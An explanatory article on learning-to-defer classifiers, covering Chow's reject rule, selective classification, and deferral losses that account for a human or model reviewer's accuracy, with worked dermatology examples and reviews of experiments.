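# Learning to defer: when a classifier passes a case to a person or a specialist model, and who should inspect it

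## What does a classifier do when it defers?

A classifier is a computer model that sorts cases into classes. It might label a photograph of a mole as benign or as melanoma, or a forum post as acceptable or hateful. An ordinary classifier answers every case, even when its answer is little better than a guess. A deferring classifier answers some cases itself and passes the others to a reviewer, who may be a doctor, a moderator or a larger and slower model. Technical papers usually call the reviewer an "expert". The deferral rule is the function that determines who decides each case. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) represents the system with a classifier f, a deferral rule g and a reviewer h, all of them functions. For an input x, the system's output is f(x) when g(x) = 0 and h(x) when g(x) = 1.

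C. K. Chow studied when a machine should reject a case instead of risking a wrong answer, first in a 1957 paper on character recognition and again in 1970. In delegating classifiers, introduced in 2004, a first model keeps the cases it classifies with confidence, and a second model learns only from the rest. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017; conference version 2018) took the reviewer's own errors into account in the decision and named this approach learning to defer. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, trace both models that abstain and systems that choose among several models back to Chow. The method has since spread to language models. Montreuil (2026), in *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, describes a lightweight router that either answers a question or sends it to a larger language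 model, and ongoing work that would make the same choice for single tokens, the word fragments from which such models build a text.

### From photograph to decision

*Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2026) uses a dermatology clinic as its running example. The numbers here are invented. The classifier receives a photograph of a mole and gives each class a probability: benign mole 0.62, melanoma 0.30, other lesion 0.08. The highest probability, 0.62, is the classifier's confidence in its answer, "benign". The deferral rule compares this confidence with a threshold that the clinic chose beforehand, 0.80. Since 0.62 is lower, the photograph goes to the dermatologist. The system outputs her diagnosis and ignores the classifier's answer. The next photograph gets 0.97 for "benign", which is above the threshold, so the classifier's label is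 final and no dermatologist sees the photograph.

The simplest deferral rule compares the classifier's confidence with a threshold. Most methods for human reviewers instead compute what Palomba and colleagues call the reject score, which estimates whether the reviewer is more likely than the classifier to be right on this case. A rule based on this score can use the photograph as well as the three probabilities, so it can account for a dermatologist being good with one sort of lesion and poor with another.

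The threshold determines how many cases the classifier keeps and how many it defers. Suppose the clinic runs its classifier on ten photographs and obtains confidences of 0.51, 0.58, 0.66, 0.79, 0.83, 0.88, 0.92, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99. A threshold of 0.80 keeps six of them, so the coverage (the share of cases kept) is 60% and the deferral rate is 40%. A threshold of 0.90 keeps four. If the dermatologist has time for only a fifth of the photographs, the clinic can set the threshold just above 0.58. Ruggieri and Pugnana advise setting the threshold this way on photographs not used in training, because confidences on the training cases may be misleading. Plotting accuracy against coverage for every threshold gives a curve, and Mozannar, Lang and colleagues use such curves to compare methods in *Who Should Predict?* (2023).

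A confidence of 0.62 means a 62% chance of being right only if the classifier is well calibrated. A well-calibrated classifier gets about 80 right out of every 100 photographs to which it gives a confidence of 0.80. If it gets only 65 right, it is overconfident, and a clinic that compares its 0.80 with a dermatologist's known accuracy of 75% will leave cases with the classifier that should go to the dermatologist.

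Good calibration is not enough to make confidence useful for deferral. A classifier that gives every photograph a confidence of 0.70 and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which photographs to defer. To be useful for that choice, confidence must tend to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. The usual measure of this is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

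Bailo (2026), in *System Switch*, measured both properties on small, fast models that choose commands in the computer game Doom. A rule-based program supplied the correct answers to 600 questions. Clef-Flash and the base version of Laya were about equally accurate, at 0.54 and 0.56. Clef-Flash was better calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for Laya, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.68 compared with 0.89. Part of Laya's advantage in AUROC came from the fixed order in which the game listed the options. After Bailo shuffled them, Laya's AUROC fell to 0.72.

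### When the kept cases improve and the system gets worse

System accuracy is the accuracy of all final decisions, whoever made them. It is easy to confuse with accuracy on the cases the classifier keeps, but the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose the clinic's classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 photographs, and the clinic then defers the 200 it is least confident about.

| | Photographs | Right if the classifier decides all | Right in the deferring system |
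|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 800 | 760 (95%) | 760 (95%) |
| Deferred | 200 | 140 (70%) | 120 (60%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 880 (88%) |

The classifier's accuracy rises from 90% on all the photographs to 95% on those it keeps, but the clinic's overall accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. This is because the dermatologist is right on only 120 of the photographs she receives, while the classifier would have been right on 140. She could still match the classifier's 90% accuracy across all the photographs if she would be right on 780 of the 800 it kept. That would mean she and the classifier find the same photographs hard. Punzi and colleagues raise this possibility as an objection to any system that calls for a person only when a case is difficult.

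Palomba and colleagues prove the identity behind the table:

change in system accuracy = deferral rate × (reviewer's accuracy on deferred cases − classifier's accuracy on deferred cases)

In this example, deferring changes overall accuracy by 0.20 × (0.60 − 0.70) = −0.02. If the dermatologist had been right on 170 of the 200 deferred cases, the change would have been 0.20 × (0.85 − 0.70) = +0.03. The formula doesn't include either party's accuracy on the cases the classifier keeps, or the reviewer's overall accuracy.

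Palomba and colleagues then estimated the bracketed difference on real data, each time using the most accurate of seven deferral methods. On a hate-speech dataset, the reviewer was only 1.9 percentage points more accurate than the classifier across all posts. On the tenth of posts that the deferral rule ranked highest, the gap was 29.5 points, so deferring only those posts adds about 3 points to system accuracy. On Galaxy Zoo, a collection of galaxy images, the classifier was more accurate than the reviewer, and the estimated difference was negative at every coverage below 70%. It was positive at coverages of 80% and 90% (6.8 and 9.6 points), but neither figure was distinguishable from zero after they corrected for the number of tests they ran.

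Bailo found that deferring to the same reviewer raised one model's accuracy and lowered another's. The reviewer was a language model that reasons at length before it answers, and it scored 0.69 by itself. When the base Laya deferred its least confident 30% of decisions, accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.75. When doomGemma, a model trained specially on the game, deferred the same share, accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.84, and at a deferral rate of 50% it fell to 0.83. Accuracy fell because the reviewer was worse than doomGemma even on the decisions where doomGemma was weakest, not because doomGemma's confidence was poor (its AUROC was 0.86).

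### Three reasons to pass a case on

Under the optimal rule given in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a classifier defers when its expected loss is greater than the reviewer's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. Expected loss can be as simple as the probability of an error. If the classifier is well calibrated, its expected loss on the photograph with a confidence of 0.62 is 0.38. If the dermatologist errs on 15% of such photographs and the clinic counts her time as 0.05 of an error, the total for asking her is 0.20. This is less than 0.38, so the photograph goes to her. Very different circumstances can make the reviewer the better choice.

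The doctor may simply be better at the case, because long practice lets her see more than the classifier does in the same photograph. But she may be better only on some kinds of case, and the classifier can be better on others. If the classifier is poor at melanomas without pigment and the doctor is even worse, Madras and colleagues would have the classifier answer despite its low confidence.

A person may have information that the classifier lacks. A dermatologist can ask whether a mole has grown, look at the rest of the patient's skin and order a biopsy. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, mention privacy as one source of this gap, since a doctor may be allowed to read records that a model's developers are not. They also point out that the deferral rule has to predict when the extra information will be decisive without having access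 to it.

The remaining reason is cost. A reviewer may be better on nearly every case, but her time costs money, so a first model that costs less to run takes the cases it can handle about as well. On large online platforms, as Mozannar and Sontag describe them, an algorithm filters the inappropriate content that is easy to detect and human moderators screen the rest. The same reasoning applies when the reviewer is a model. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe an energy-efficient model that reads only a few features of each input and defers to a more demanding model that reads them all. In the Doom experiments, one of the small models took a median of 29 milliseconds per decision, while the reasoning model wrote a median of 1,300 tokens per answer. Bailo's combination of the base Laya with this reasoning model called the reasoning model on 30% of decisions and scored 0.75, against 0.69 for the reasoning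 model alone. The margin of error on that difference includes zero, and the combination scored slightly lower when the options were shuffled and the first model was chosen on separate games. The case for the combination is therefore that it calls the reasoning model less often with accuracy near that model's own, rather than that it is more accurate than both of its parts.

These reasons call for different remedies. More training photographs may close a gap in skill, but they won't supply a biopsy result that the classifier never receives. A gap in price depends on what the reviewer charges and how long she takes.

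### Doubt that more data would remove, and doubt that it would not

Low confidence can come from two sources, and a single probability does not show which one is responsible. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates this with a weather forecaster. She can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or she can estimate the chance at 20% and be quite unsure of that estimate because she has little data. The uncertainty in the 50% is aleatoric, which means it comes from the weather itself, and more records of the same kind will not reduce it. The uncertainty about the 20% is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data would reduce it.

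One way to separate them is to train many models and see whether they agree. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021), which concerns treatments that unfold over several steps, splits the variance of a predicted outcome like this:

total variance = average variance within each plausible model + variance between the models' average predictions

The within-model term is aleatoric and the between-model term is epistemic. Suppose the clinic trains ten classifiers on different samples of its photographs, coding melanoma as 1 and anything else as 0. All ten give photograph A a melanoma probability of 0.5. For photograph B, five give 0.95 and five give 0.05. Both photographs have an average probability of 0.5 and a total variance of 0.25. A's variance is all within the models, so all of the doubt is aleatoric. B's variance is 0.0475 within the models and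 0.2025 between them, so about four fifths of the doubt comes from the models' disagreement, which more photographs of that sort of lesion would probably settle.

The problem would be worse if photograph B were unlike anything in the training data and the classifier still reported high confidence. Punzi and colleagues attribute this high confidence to ordinary training, which leaves a model no option except to predict. A classifier that defers only when its confidence falls below a threshold will not defer such a case. Ruggieri and Pugnana therefore treat ambiguous cases, which lie near the border between two classes, separately from novel ones, which lie far from all the training data. Novel cases need a separate detector, such as one that flags patients younger than any in the training set.

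Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the source of a classifier's uncertainty might not matter if the classifier had to answer every case. When it can pass a case on, the source affects whether doing so will help. Photograph B is a good candidate for a dermatologist who has seen hundreds of such lesions, since she may well have the knowledge that the models lack. Whether she can help with photograph A depends on what she gets to see. If she has only the same picture, she will be guessing too, and the referral will waste her time. A biopsy could still resolve the doubt, which is irreducible only for someone limited to the picture.

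*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* applies the same distinction to language models that carry out tasks for a user. The agent has to ask the user about an ambiguous request, because searching through documents won't reveal what the user meant. Asking is little use when the agent is missing a fact that the user may not know either.

Clinicians seem to distinguish between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a survey about AI systems that prescribe medication, presented one scenario of each kind without naming the kinds. Among respondents, 59.8% said the two scenarios called for fundamentally different approaches to reviewing the case, and 22.7% would have handled both the same way. In the aleatoric scenario, 71.0% wanted a summary of the competing options and 15.3% wanted the system to abstain. In the epistemic scenario, 36.9% wanted the summary and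 46.9% wanted the system to abstain. These are stated preferences about hypothetical patients, and they don't show whether clinicians decide more accurately when they get the display they asked for.

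## How does deferring differ from rejecting a case?

A classifier that rejects a case withholds its answer and incurs a fixed penalty, regardless of who reviews the case next. A deferral rule also takes the reviewer's accuracy into account. The two rules often pick the same cases, but they differ when the reviewer is much better at some kinds of case than at others. Rejection came first, and deferral rules reuse most of its mathematics.

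### Chow's rule

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated early machine reading of characters distorted by worn print and electrical noise as a problem in statistical decision theory. Chow gave a weight to each type of error, to rejection and to correct recognition, and looked for the system with the lowest expected total weight. In the simplest version, a right answer has a weight of 0, a wrong answer has a weight of 1, and every rejection has the same weight, c.

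Suppose the clinic knows the true probability of each class for a photograph. Naming a class costs, on average, the probability that this class is wrong. The cheapest class to name is therefore the most probable one, and naming it costs 1 − confidence. Rejecting the photograph costs c. Each photograph adds its own cost to the total, so the total is lowest when the classifier takes the cheaper option every time:

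reject when 1 − confidence > c, which is the same as confidence < 1 − c

This is Chow's rule. The clinic's threshold of 0.80 corresponds to c = 0.20, so five rejected photographs carry the same total penalty as one wrong diagnosis.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with two classes and c = 0.2, the rule only requires knowing whether a class has a probability above 0.8. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so a method can learn when to reject without estimating the probabilities.

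With two classes, confidence never falls below 0.5, so rejection can only help if its penalty is less than half the penalty for an error. Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, also derives the limit when the two errors have different penalties. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a missed melanoma and 1 for a false alarm, and let p be the probability of melanoma. The expected penalty is 10p for answering "benign" and 1 − p for answering "melanoma". The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at p = 1/11, where both are about 0.91. Rejection can therefore help if its penalty is below about 0.91. In general, the limit is the product of the two error penalties divided by their sum.

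All this assumes correct probabilities, but a real classifier only has estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates are inaccurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, if a clinic's classifier is overconfident only when it answers "benign", the clinic could require more confidence for that answer and keep the same threshold for "melanoma".

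### Fixing a share of cases instead of a cost

Many organisations can't say what c is, because they have no common unit for, say, a wrong diagnosis and ten minutes of a dermatologist's time. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives this difficulty as a reason for looking beyond the cost-based version. In Pietraszek's simulations, the assumed costs had a large effect on how many cases the classifier rejected.

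A user can instead fix the coverage, or the error rate on the kept cases, and set the threshold to match. For example, the user might ask for at most 2% errors and as much coverage as that allows. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, use the term selective classification for any classifier with a reject option. They describe each classifier by its coverage and its selective risk, the average loss on the cases it keeps. Pietraszek distinguishes three versions of the problem. The table applies them to the ten photographs from the clinic, whose confidences ran from 0.51 to 0.99, assuming the classifier is well calibrated.

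| Version | What the clinic fixes | What the rule optimises | Photographs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based | A rejection costs 0.15 of an error | Lowest total cost | The five above 0.85 |
| Bounded-abstention | At most half may be rejected | Lowest error rate among those kept | The same five |
| Bounded-improvement | At most 6% errors among those kept | Highest coverage | The same five (5.8% expected errors; a sixth would make it 7.7%) |

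The three versions agree because, as Franc and colleagues prove, they have the same kind of optimal solution. It combines the best available classifier with a threshold on the expected loss of its answer, though some versions may need a weighted coin toss for cases exactly on the threshold. In the cost-based version, the threshold is the cost of rejection. In the other two, it depends on the mix of cases, so the clinic has to estimate it from data. The bounded-improvement threshold can also be looser than the target. The least certain photograph among the five has a 12% chance of a wrong label, twice the permitted average, but the rule keeps it because the classifier is sure enough of the other four to keep the average within the limit.

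Bounded abstention suits a clinic whose limit is staff time. If 500 photographs arrive each day and the dermatologist can read 100, the classifier may reject at most 20%. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends this version when nobody can specify the cost of abstaining precisely but processing rejected cases is the bottleneck. Along with the cost-based rule, Chow also considered minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate. For bounded improvement, Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* starts with an already trained neural network. The user sets an acceptable error rate, and the method rejects enough cases to meet it with high probability.

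El-Yaniv and Wiener also ask whether a classifier could avoid all errors on the cases it keeps by rejecting the others. They assume labels without noise and a known family of candidate classifiers, one of which is always right. Their strategy retains every candidate that fits all the training examples and answers only when those candidates all agree. The answer must then be correct, because the perfect candidate is among them. If the family is finite, the share of rejected cases shrinks as the training set grows. If it is infinite, there may be no useful guarantee. Even for classifiers that separate the classes by a straight line, they construct a distribution of cases on which any method that ensures zero error must reject everything.

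None of these rules depends on what happens after a rejection. Pietraszek mentions that a human expert or a more expensive classifier could decide the rejected cases, but leaves that step outside the paper's scope. Coverage and selective risk would stay the same even if the dermatologist got every rejected photograph wrong. Punzi and colleagues say nobody has thoroughly investigated how much the reject option benefits people who work with such a classifier.

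Chow's rule can account for a clinic's dermatologist only through c, the fixed penalty for rejecting a case. If she errs on 10% of photographs and the clinic counts her time on each as 0.05 of an error, it can set c at 0.15. The rule then applies 0.15 to every photograph, even though 10% is her average error rate and she may err more often on some photographs than on others.

### Putting the reviewer into the loss

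Madras and colleagues replaced the constant with the reviewer's actual loss on each case. Let s be 0 if the classifier keeps a case and 1 if it passes the case on. Let y be the correct class, m the classifier's answer and d the reviewer's answer. The loss ℓ measures how bad an answer is, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Summed over all cases, the two training objectives are:

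rejection loss = Σ [(1 − s) × ℓ(y, m) + s × c]

deferral loss = Σ [(1 − s) × ℓ(y, m) + s × ℓ(y, d)]

The two losses differ only in the last term. In the rejection loss, the penalty for passing a case is the same regardless of who decides it or how well. The deferral loss instead uses the loss from the reviewer's answer, so the total is the loss of the whole system.

Rejection is a special case of deferral. The deferral loss can include a fixed penalty γ for every case the reviewer sees, so that a passed case adds ℓ(y, d) + γ to the loss. If the reviewer's loss is the same number α on every case, a passed case adds α + γ. Setting γ = c − α makes this equal to c, the penalty for a rejected case. The two losses are then identical for every classifier and every choice of cases to pass, so the same solution minimises both.

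If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, a reviewer with a constant loss must be always right or always wrong. For choosing which cases to pass, though, it is enough that her expected loss is constant given what the classifier can see. A doctor who errs on 10% of every kind of case the classifier can distinguish meets this condition, with α = 0.10.

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) derives the same relation starting from deferral. Its deferral objective has one term for the reviewer's loss and another that penalizes consulting her. Removing the first term gives the rejection objective. This amounts to assuming that the reviewer makes no errors, so the penalty is the only reason not to consult her.

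Real doctors are better at some cases than others. Madras and colleagues give the example of melanomas without pigment, which the model diagnoses poorly and the doctor diagnoses even worse. A rejection rule considers only the model's errors, so it passes every case that might be one of these melanomas to the doctor. The deferral loss also counts the doctor's errors, so the model keeps those cases. If the doctor knows some other illness especially well, the model should pass those cases more readily than its own uncertainty would suggest. Likewise, if a doctor's decisions are biased against a group of patients, a less biased model should defer fewer of that group's cases.

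### A thousand cases

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. A clinic has 1,000 cases, of which 800 are clear. The classifier finds the other 200 hard, and these fall into two groups of 100, B and C.

| Group | Cases | Classifier right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 784 (98%) | 760 (95%) |
| B | 100 | 70 (70%) | 90 (90%) |
| C | 100 | 60 (60%) | 50 (50%) |
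| All | 1,000 | 914 | 900 |

Suppose the classifier is well calibrated, so its confidence is 0.98 on a clear case, 0.70 in group B and 0.60 in group C. The doctor has time for 100 cases. A rule that passes on the cases where the classifier is least confident sends her group C, where she is right on 50 and the classifier would have been right on 60. The clinic then gets 904 right answers, ten fewer than without her, whereas passing her group B instead gives 934.

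| Cases passed to the doctor | Right answers in the whole system | Accuracy on the kept cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 914 | 91.4% |
| C | 904 | 94.9% |
| B and C | 924 | 98.0% |
| B | 934 | 93.8% |
| All | 900 | No cases kept |

No value of c makes Chow's rule pass only group B to the doctor. If c is between 0.30 and 0.40, the rule rejects only C. If c is between 0.02 and 0.30, it rejects both B and C. The doctor's average error rate is 10%. A clinic that therefore sets c = 0.10 gets 924, the best result possible with any single threshold here, but uses twice as much of her time as the best solution.

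A deferral rule compares the classifier's and the doctor's error rates within each group. In group B the classifier errs on 30% of cases and the doctor on 10%, so the rule sends those cases to the doctor. It would still do so with a penalty of up to 0.20 errors per consultation. In group C the classifier errs on 40% and the doctor on 50%, so the classifier keeps those cases. Although the doctor is less accurate than the classifier overall, the two together make fewer errors than either alone.

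Of the two ways to use 100 consultations, passing C gives higher accuracy on the kept cases (94.9% against 93.8%) but produces 30 more wrong decisions overall.

### Experiments with simulated reviewers

Madras and colleagues tested their loss on two real datasets. In each test, the reviewer was a neural network that received information the classifier didn't have. One dataset, COMPAS, published by the news organisation ProPublica, contains records of criminal defendants, and the task was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. The classifier's inputs were age, sex, earlier charges and details of the current charge. The reviewer's inputs also included whether the defendant went on to reoffend violently. The reviewer's error rate was 24%, against 29% for a baseline classifier.

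The Heritage Health data cover patients and their insurance claims. The task was to predict whether a patient's Charlson Index, a measure of other illnesses that is related to the risk of death, was above zero. The reviewer was also given the patient's main group of conditions, such as stroke or pneumonia. The reviewer erred on 16% of cases and the baseline on 21%.

The experiment closest to the example of groups B and C made a simulated reviewer less accurate on one subgroup: defendants below the mean age in COMPAS, and men in the health data. It flipped each of the reviewer's decisions in that subgroup with a probability of 30%. With this change, a reviewer that errs on 24% of a group will err on about 40% of it. The flipping made the reviewer less accurate overall than the classifier, even though the reviewer still had the extra information.

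On COMPAS, the system was more accurate at every deferral rate when its model was trained with the deferral loss rather than the rejection loss. The best deferring models also beat both the reviewer alone and the baseline classifier alone. Roughly the first 40% of cases that the deferring model passed on improved the system's accuracy. For the rejecting model, the first 10% of passed cases were not much more useful than the last 10%. On both datasets, the deferring models passed more cases from the subgroup where the reviewer was reliable and fewer from the other, especially compared with the rejecting models. The most accurate deferring models also had the highest accuracy on their weakest subgroup, so their higher overall accuracy did not come from sacrificing accuracy for the worst-served people.

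This result depended on the deferral rule's inputs. A simpler version of the method set two thresholds on the classifier's score and deferred every case that scored between them. That version can't adapt to a reviewer who is worse with young defendants, because the score alone doesn't indicate a defendant's age. The experiment with the inconsistent reviewer therefore used a rule trained on the details of the case as well as the score. Later work replaced this training method with losses that have firmer guarantees.

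They also measured fairness by how far false positive and false negative rates differed between two groups (black and non-black defendants, or patients above and below 70). With an accurate reviewer that ignored fairness, the deferring systems had a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than the rejecting ones. With a reviewer deliberately trained to be biased, the deferring model counteracted the bias by passing on cases from the two groups at different rates, and it adjusted how much it deferred overall. They also tested the theorem with the fairness term included, which changes the form of the loss so that the proof doesn't apply. A model trained to defer to a perfect reviewer still behaved almost identically to one trained to reject.

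The experiments show that a model can find a reviewer's weakness and work around it when the weakness is stable and the inputs reveal it, but they can't establish that human weaknesses are like this. Random flips in one subgroup are unusually regular, while a tired judge's errors may depend on the time of day, which isn't in the case file. The simulated reviewers were neural networks of the same design as the classifier, so their errors may resemble its errors more than a person's would, or less. They also didn't slow down or lose concentration when they received only difficult cases. On COMPAS, the reviewers were given information about violent reoffences, which no judge could have at a bail hearing, and a violent reoffence settles the question the reviewer has to answer. Madras and colleagues simulated their reviewers because real decision data are difficult to obtain and evaluate, and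 anyone using the method in a clinic or a court will have the same difficulty.

### The case for plain rejection

A rejection rule needs only cases with correct labels, while a deferral rule also needs the reviewer's past decisions on training cases, as Punzi and colleagues note. Ruggieri and Pugnana add that these decisions typically exist for only a small sample, which may not be enough. If the clinic has only 20 of the doctor's past decisions in group C and she was right on ten, the 95% margin of error on her accuracy is about 22 percentage points, so the clinic can't tell whether she is better or worse than a classifier that is right on 60%. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists missing reviewer annotations and changing reviewers among the problems that recent research on deferral has taken up.

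A change of staff can turn a good deferral rule into a harmful one. Suppose the doctor leaves, and her successor is right on 50% of group B, 90% of group C and the same 95% of clear cases. The successor's overall accuracy is the same, but the old rule still passes group B, so the system now gets 894 cases right, 20 fewer than the classifier alone. A rejection rule that passes the 100 least confident cases gets 944. Rejection does well here by luck, since it did badly with the first doctor. But its threshold never depended on who was on duty, so the clinic has nothing to retrain. Madras and colleagues suggest training on decisions from many reviewers, because research has found that people share some tendencies in judgement. This would help with weaknesses most doctors share, but would do little about the difference between these two.

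Plain rejection also loses little accuracy when reviewers are uniformly good. If the doctor is right on 95% of every group, Chow's rule with c = 0.05 and the deferral rule both pass B and C, and the system gets 974 cases right. Small variations in her accuracy don't change which cases are passed. At 97% on B and 93% on C, she is still far better than the classifier on both. Modelling the reviewer changes a decision only when, on some recognisable kind of case, her average accuracy wrongly predicts whether she or the classifier does better.

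Some uses have no reviewer to model. El-Yaniv and Wiener mention applications that can tolerate leaving some cases unanswered, or that need an error rate no ordinary classifier can reach. A laboratory that screens thousands of samples and discards the doubtful ones loses some material with each discard, and a constant penalty describes that loss well.

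## How can a classifier be trained around its reviewer's strengths?

In the example of groups B and C, the choice of rule affected which cases went to the doctor but not the classifier itself. If the doctor decides every case in group B, the classifier's accuracy on that group no longer affects any patient, so its training could concentrate on the other cases. Joint training allows this by fitting the classifier and the deferral rule together.

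### The rule that joint training aims for

Mozannar and Sontag use the deferral loss of Madras and colleagues, counting each wrong final decision as 1 and each right one as 0. Averaged over all cases, this system loss is the error rate of the whole system. As with Chow's rule, it is lowest when the system takes the better option on every case. Let p be the reviewer's chance of being right on cases that look like this one to the classifier. The Bayes-optimal rule is then:

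defer when p ≥ the highest class probability

If the clinic charges a fee for each consultation, it subtracts the fee from p before comparing.

This rule assumes that the classifier knows the true probabilities. Nobody can beat such a classifier using the same information, which is why Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, attribute a reviewer's advantage over it to her additional knowledge. Real classifiers learn from limited data and can represent only some patterns, so a reviewer may beat them even when she sees only the same photograph.

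### Why a classifier should neglect some cases

The Bayes-optimal classifier is the same with or without a reviewer, since it always names the most probable class. This suggests a simple method, which Raghu and colleagues proposed in 2019. A clinic trains its classifier in the ordinary way, trains a second model to predict when the reviewer will be right, and compares the classifier's and the reviewer's probabilities of being right on each case. This comparison gives the best rule for deferring if both models are good enough.

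Mozannar and Sontag give an example where it fails. The population has two groups, and the reviewer classifies the larger one perfectly. In part of the larger group, only a complicated curved boundary separates the classes. In the rest, the classifier's inputs don't distinguish the classes, but the reviewer has extra information that does. In the smaller group, a straight line separates the classes about as well as any boundary could. The classifier and the deferral rule can each draw only one straight line.

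A classifier trained on both groups will probably draw a line that suits neither. The best solution uses the deferral rule's line to separate the groups and the classifier's line only for the smaller one. In a made-up example, a clinic has 700 photographs from the larger group and 300 from the smaller. The dermatologist gets all of the 700 right but only half of the 300.

| Classifier trained on | Right in the larger group (700) | Right in the smaller group (300) | Classifier alone | System, with the larger group deferred |
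|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 525 | 180 | 705 | 880 |
| The smaller group | 350 | 294 | 644 | 994 |

The second classifier gets 61 fewer photographs right on its own, but the system that uses it gets 114 more right. Comparing confidences would lead to the first system, because that method finishes training the classifier before taking the reviewer into account.

### Deferral as an extra class

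The system loss is hard to minimise directly because it counts errors. A small change to a network's weights usually changes no decision, so the count stays the same and doesn't show which way to adjust the weights. Mozannar and Sontag replace the count with a smooth surrogate loss that treats "defer" as one more class.

For three diagnoses, the network has four outputs. The softmax function converts the network's raw scores into outputs by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total, which makes the outputs positive and makes them add up to 1. The system then acts on the highest output. If that output belongs to a diagnosis, the diagnosis is final, and if it belongs to "defer", the dermatologist decides. Each training case has a loss with two terms:

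loss = −log(output for the correct class) − [reviewer right] × log(output for "defer")

The bracket is 1 if the reviewer was right on this case and 0 if she was wrong. Suppose a mole is benign and the outputs are 0.5 for benign, 0.2 for melanoma, 0.1 for other lesions and 0.2 for "defer". If the dermatologist got this mole wrong, the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69, the same as in ordinary training. If she got it right, the second term adds −log 0.2 = 1.61, and training favors a higher output for "defer" as well as for "benign". Since the outputs add up to 1, a higher output for one leaves less for the other.

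To check that this competition ends in the right rule, consider a large number of photographs that look identical to the network. Let P(k) be the true probability of class k among them, o(k) the network's output for that class, and q its output for "defer". The average loss is:

−Σ P(k) log o(k) − p log q

Moving a little output from one class to another lowers this sum unless the ratio of weight to output is the same everywhere. The loss is therefore lowest when every output is proportional to its weight. The class weights P(k) add up to 1 and the weight on "defer" is p, so the total weight is 1 + p:

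o(k) = P(k) / (1 + p)  and  q = p / (1 + p)

Dividing all the weights by the same number preserves their order, so the output for "defer" is highest exactly when p is higher than every class probability. This matches the Bayes-optimal rule, so the surrogate is consistent. For the photograph with probabilities 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08 and a reviewer with p = 0.85, the ideal outputs are 0.34, 0.16 and 0.04 for the three diagnoses and 0.46 for "defer".

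Mozannar and Sontag also allow a weight α on the first term whenever the reviewer is right. Setting α below 1 makes training put less emphasis on classifying cases the reviewer already gets right. Verma and Nalisnick note that the surrogate is consistent only when α = 1.

That restriction matters for the two-group problem that motivated joint training. Mozannar and Sontag simulated 200 versions of it with linear models. With α = 0, their method beat comparing confidences by 6.4 percentage points on average (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1) and did about as well as a method given the group labels. With α = 0.5, or with α = 1, which has the guarantee, it only matched comparing confidences, because the linear model was still being fitted to the reviewer's cases.

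### The first image experiments

The 2020 experiments with neural networks used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. In one test, a simulated reviewer was always right on five classes and guessed on the other five. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached a system accuracy of 70.12%, while comparing confidences reached 62.33%. Mozannar and Sontag attribute the gap to data efficiency, since comparing confidences requires two networks and joint training only one.

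Joint training's lead was much smaller with all the training images. On CIFAR-10, it was about 1 point, averaged over reviewers who knew different numbers of classes. On CIFAR-100, it was 1.6 points for reviewers who knew between 30 and 90 of the 100 classes. Mozannar and Sontag had also weakened the CIFAR-10 classifier on purpose. It was 90.47% accurate by itself, while a larger, better-tuned network of the same type could reach 96.2%.

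A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with a multiclass version of Madras and colleagues' loss never learned to defer. As it memorised the training images, its loss on them fell towards zero while the reviewer's loss stayed constant, so keeping every case always looked better during training.

### Estimating the reviewer's chance of being right

A clinic may need p itself, for instance to subtract a consultation fee or to warn staff that the dermatologist is likely to err on a deferred case. Rearranging the formula for q gives an estimate:

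p = q / (1 − q)

A "defer" output of q = 0.46 correctly gives p = 0.85, the estimated probability that the reviewer is right. An output of 0.5 gives p = 1, and anything higher gives an impossible probability, such as 150% at q = 0.6. This can happen because softmax can produce any q between 0 and 1, although the ideal q never exceeds 0.5.

Verma and Nalisnick illustrate how easily a network's "defer" output can exceed one half. If two classes are equally likely and the reviewer is always right, the ideal outputs are ¼ for each class and ½ for "defer". A network that puts almost everything on "defer" makes the same decision, and its outputs seem to describe a perfect reviewer and a useless classifier more naturally. The mistake doesn't affect accuracy, because the case goes to the reviewer either way.

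The problem also occurred in practice. Verma and Nalisnick trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a simulated reviewer who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the others. The estimate of p was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. After they capped these estimates at 1, the reviewer's estimated and actual accuracy differed by an average of 7.58 percentage points.

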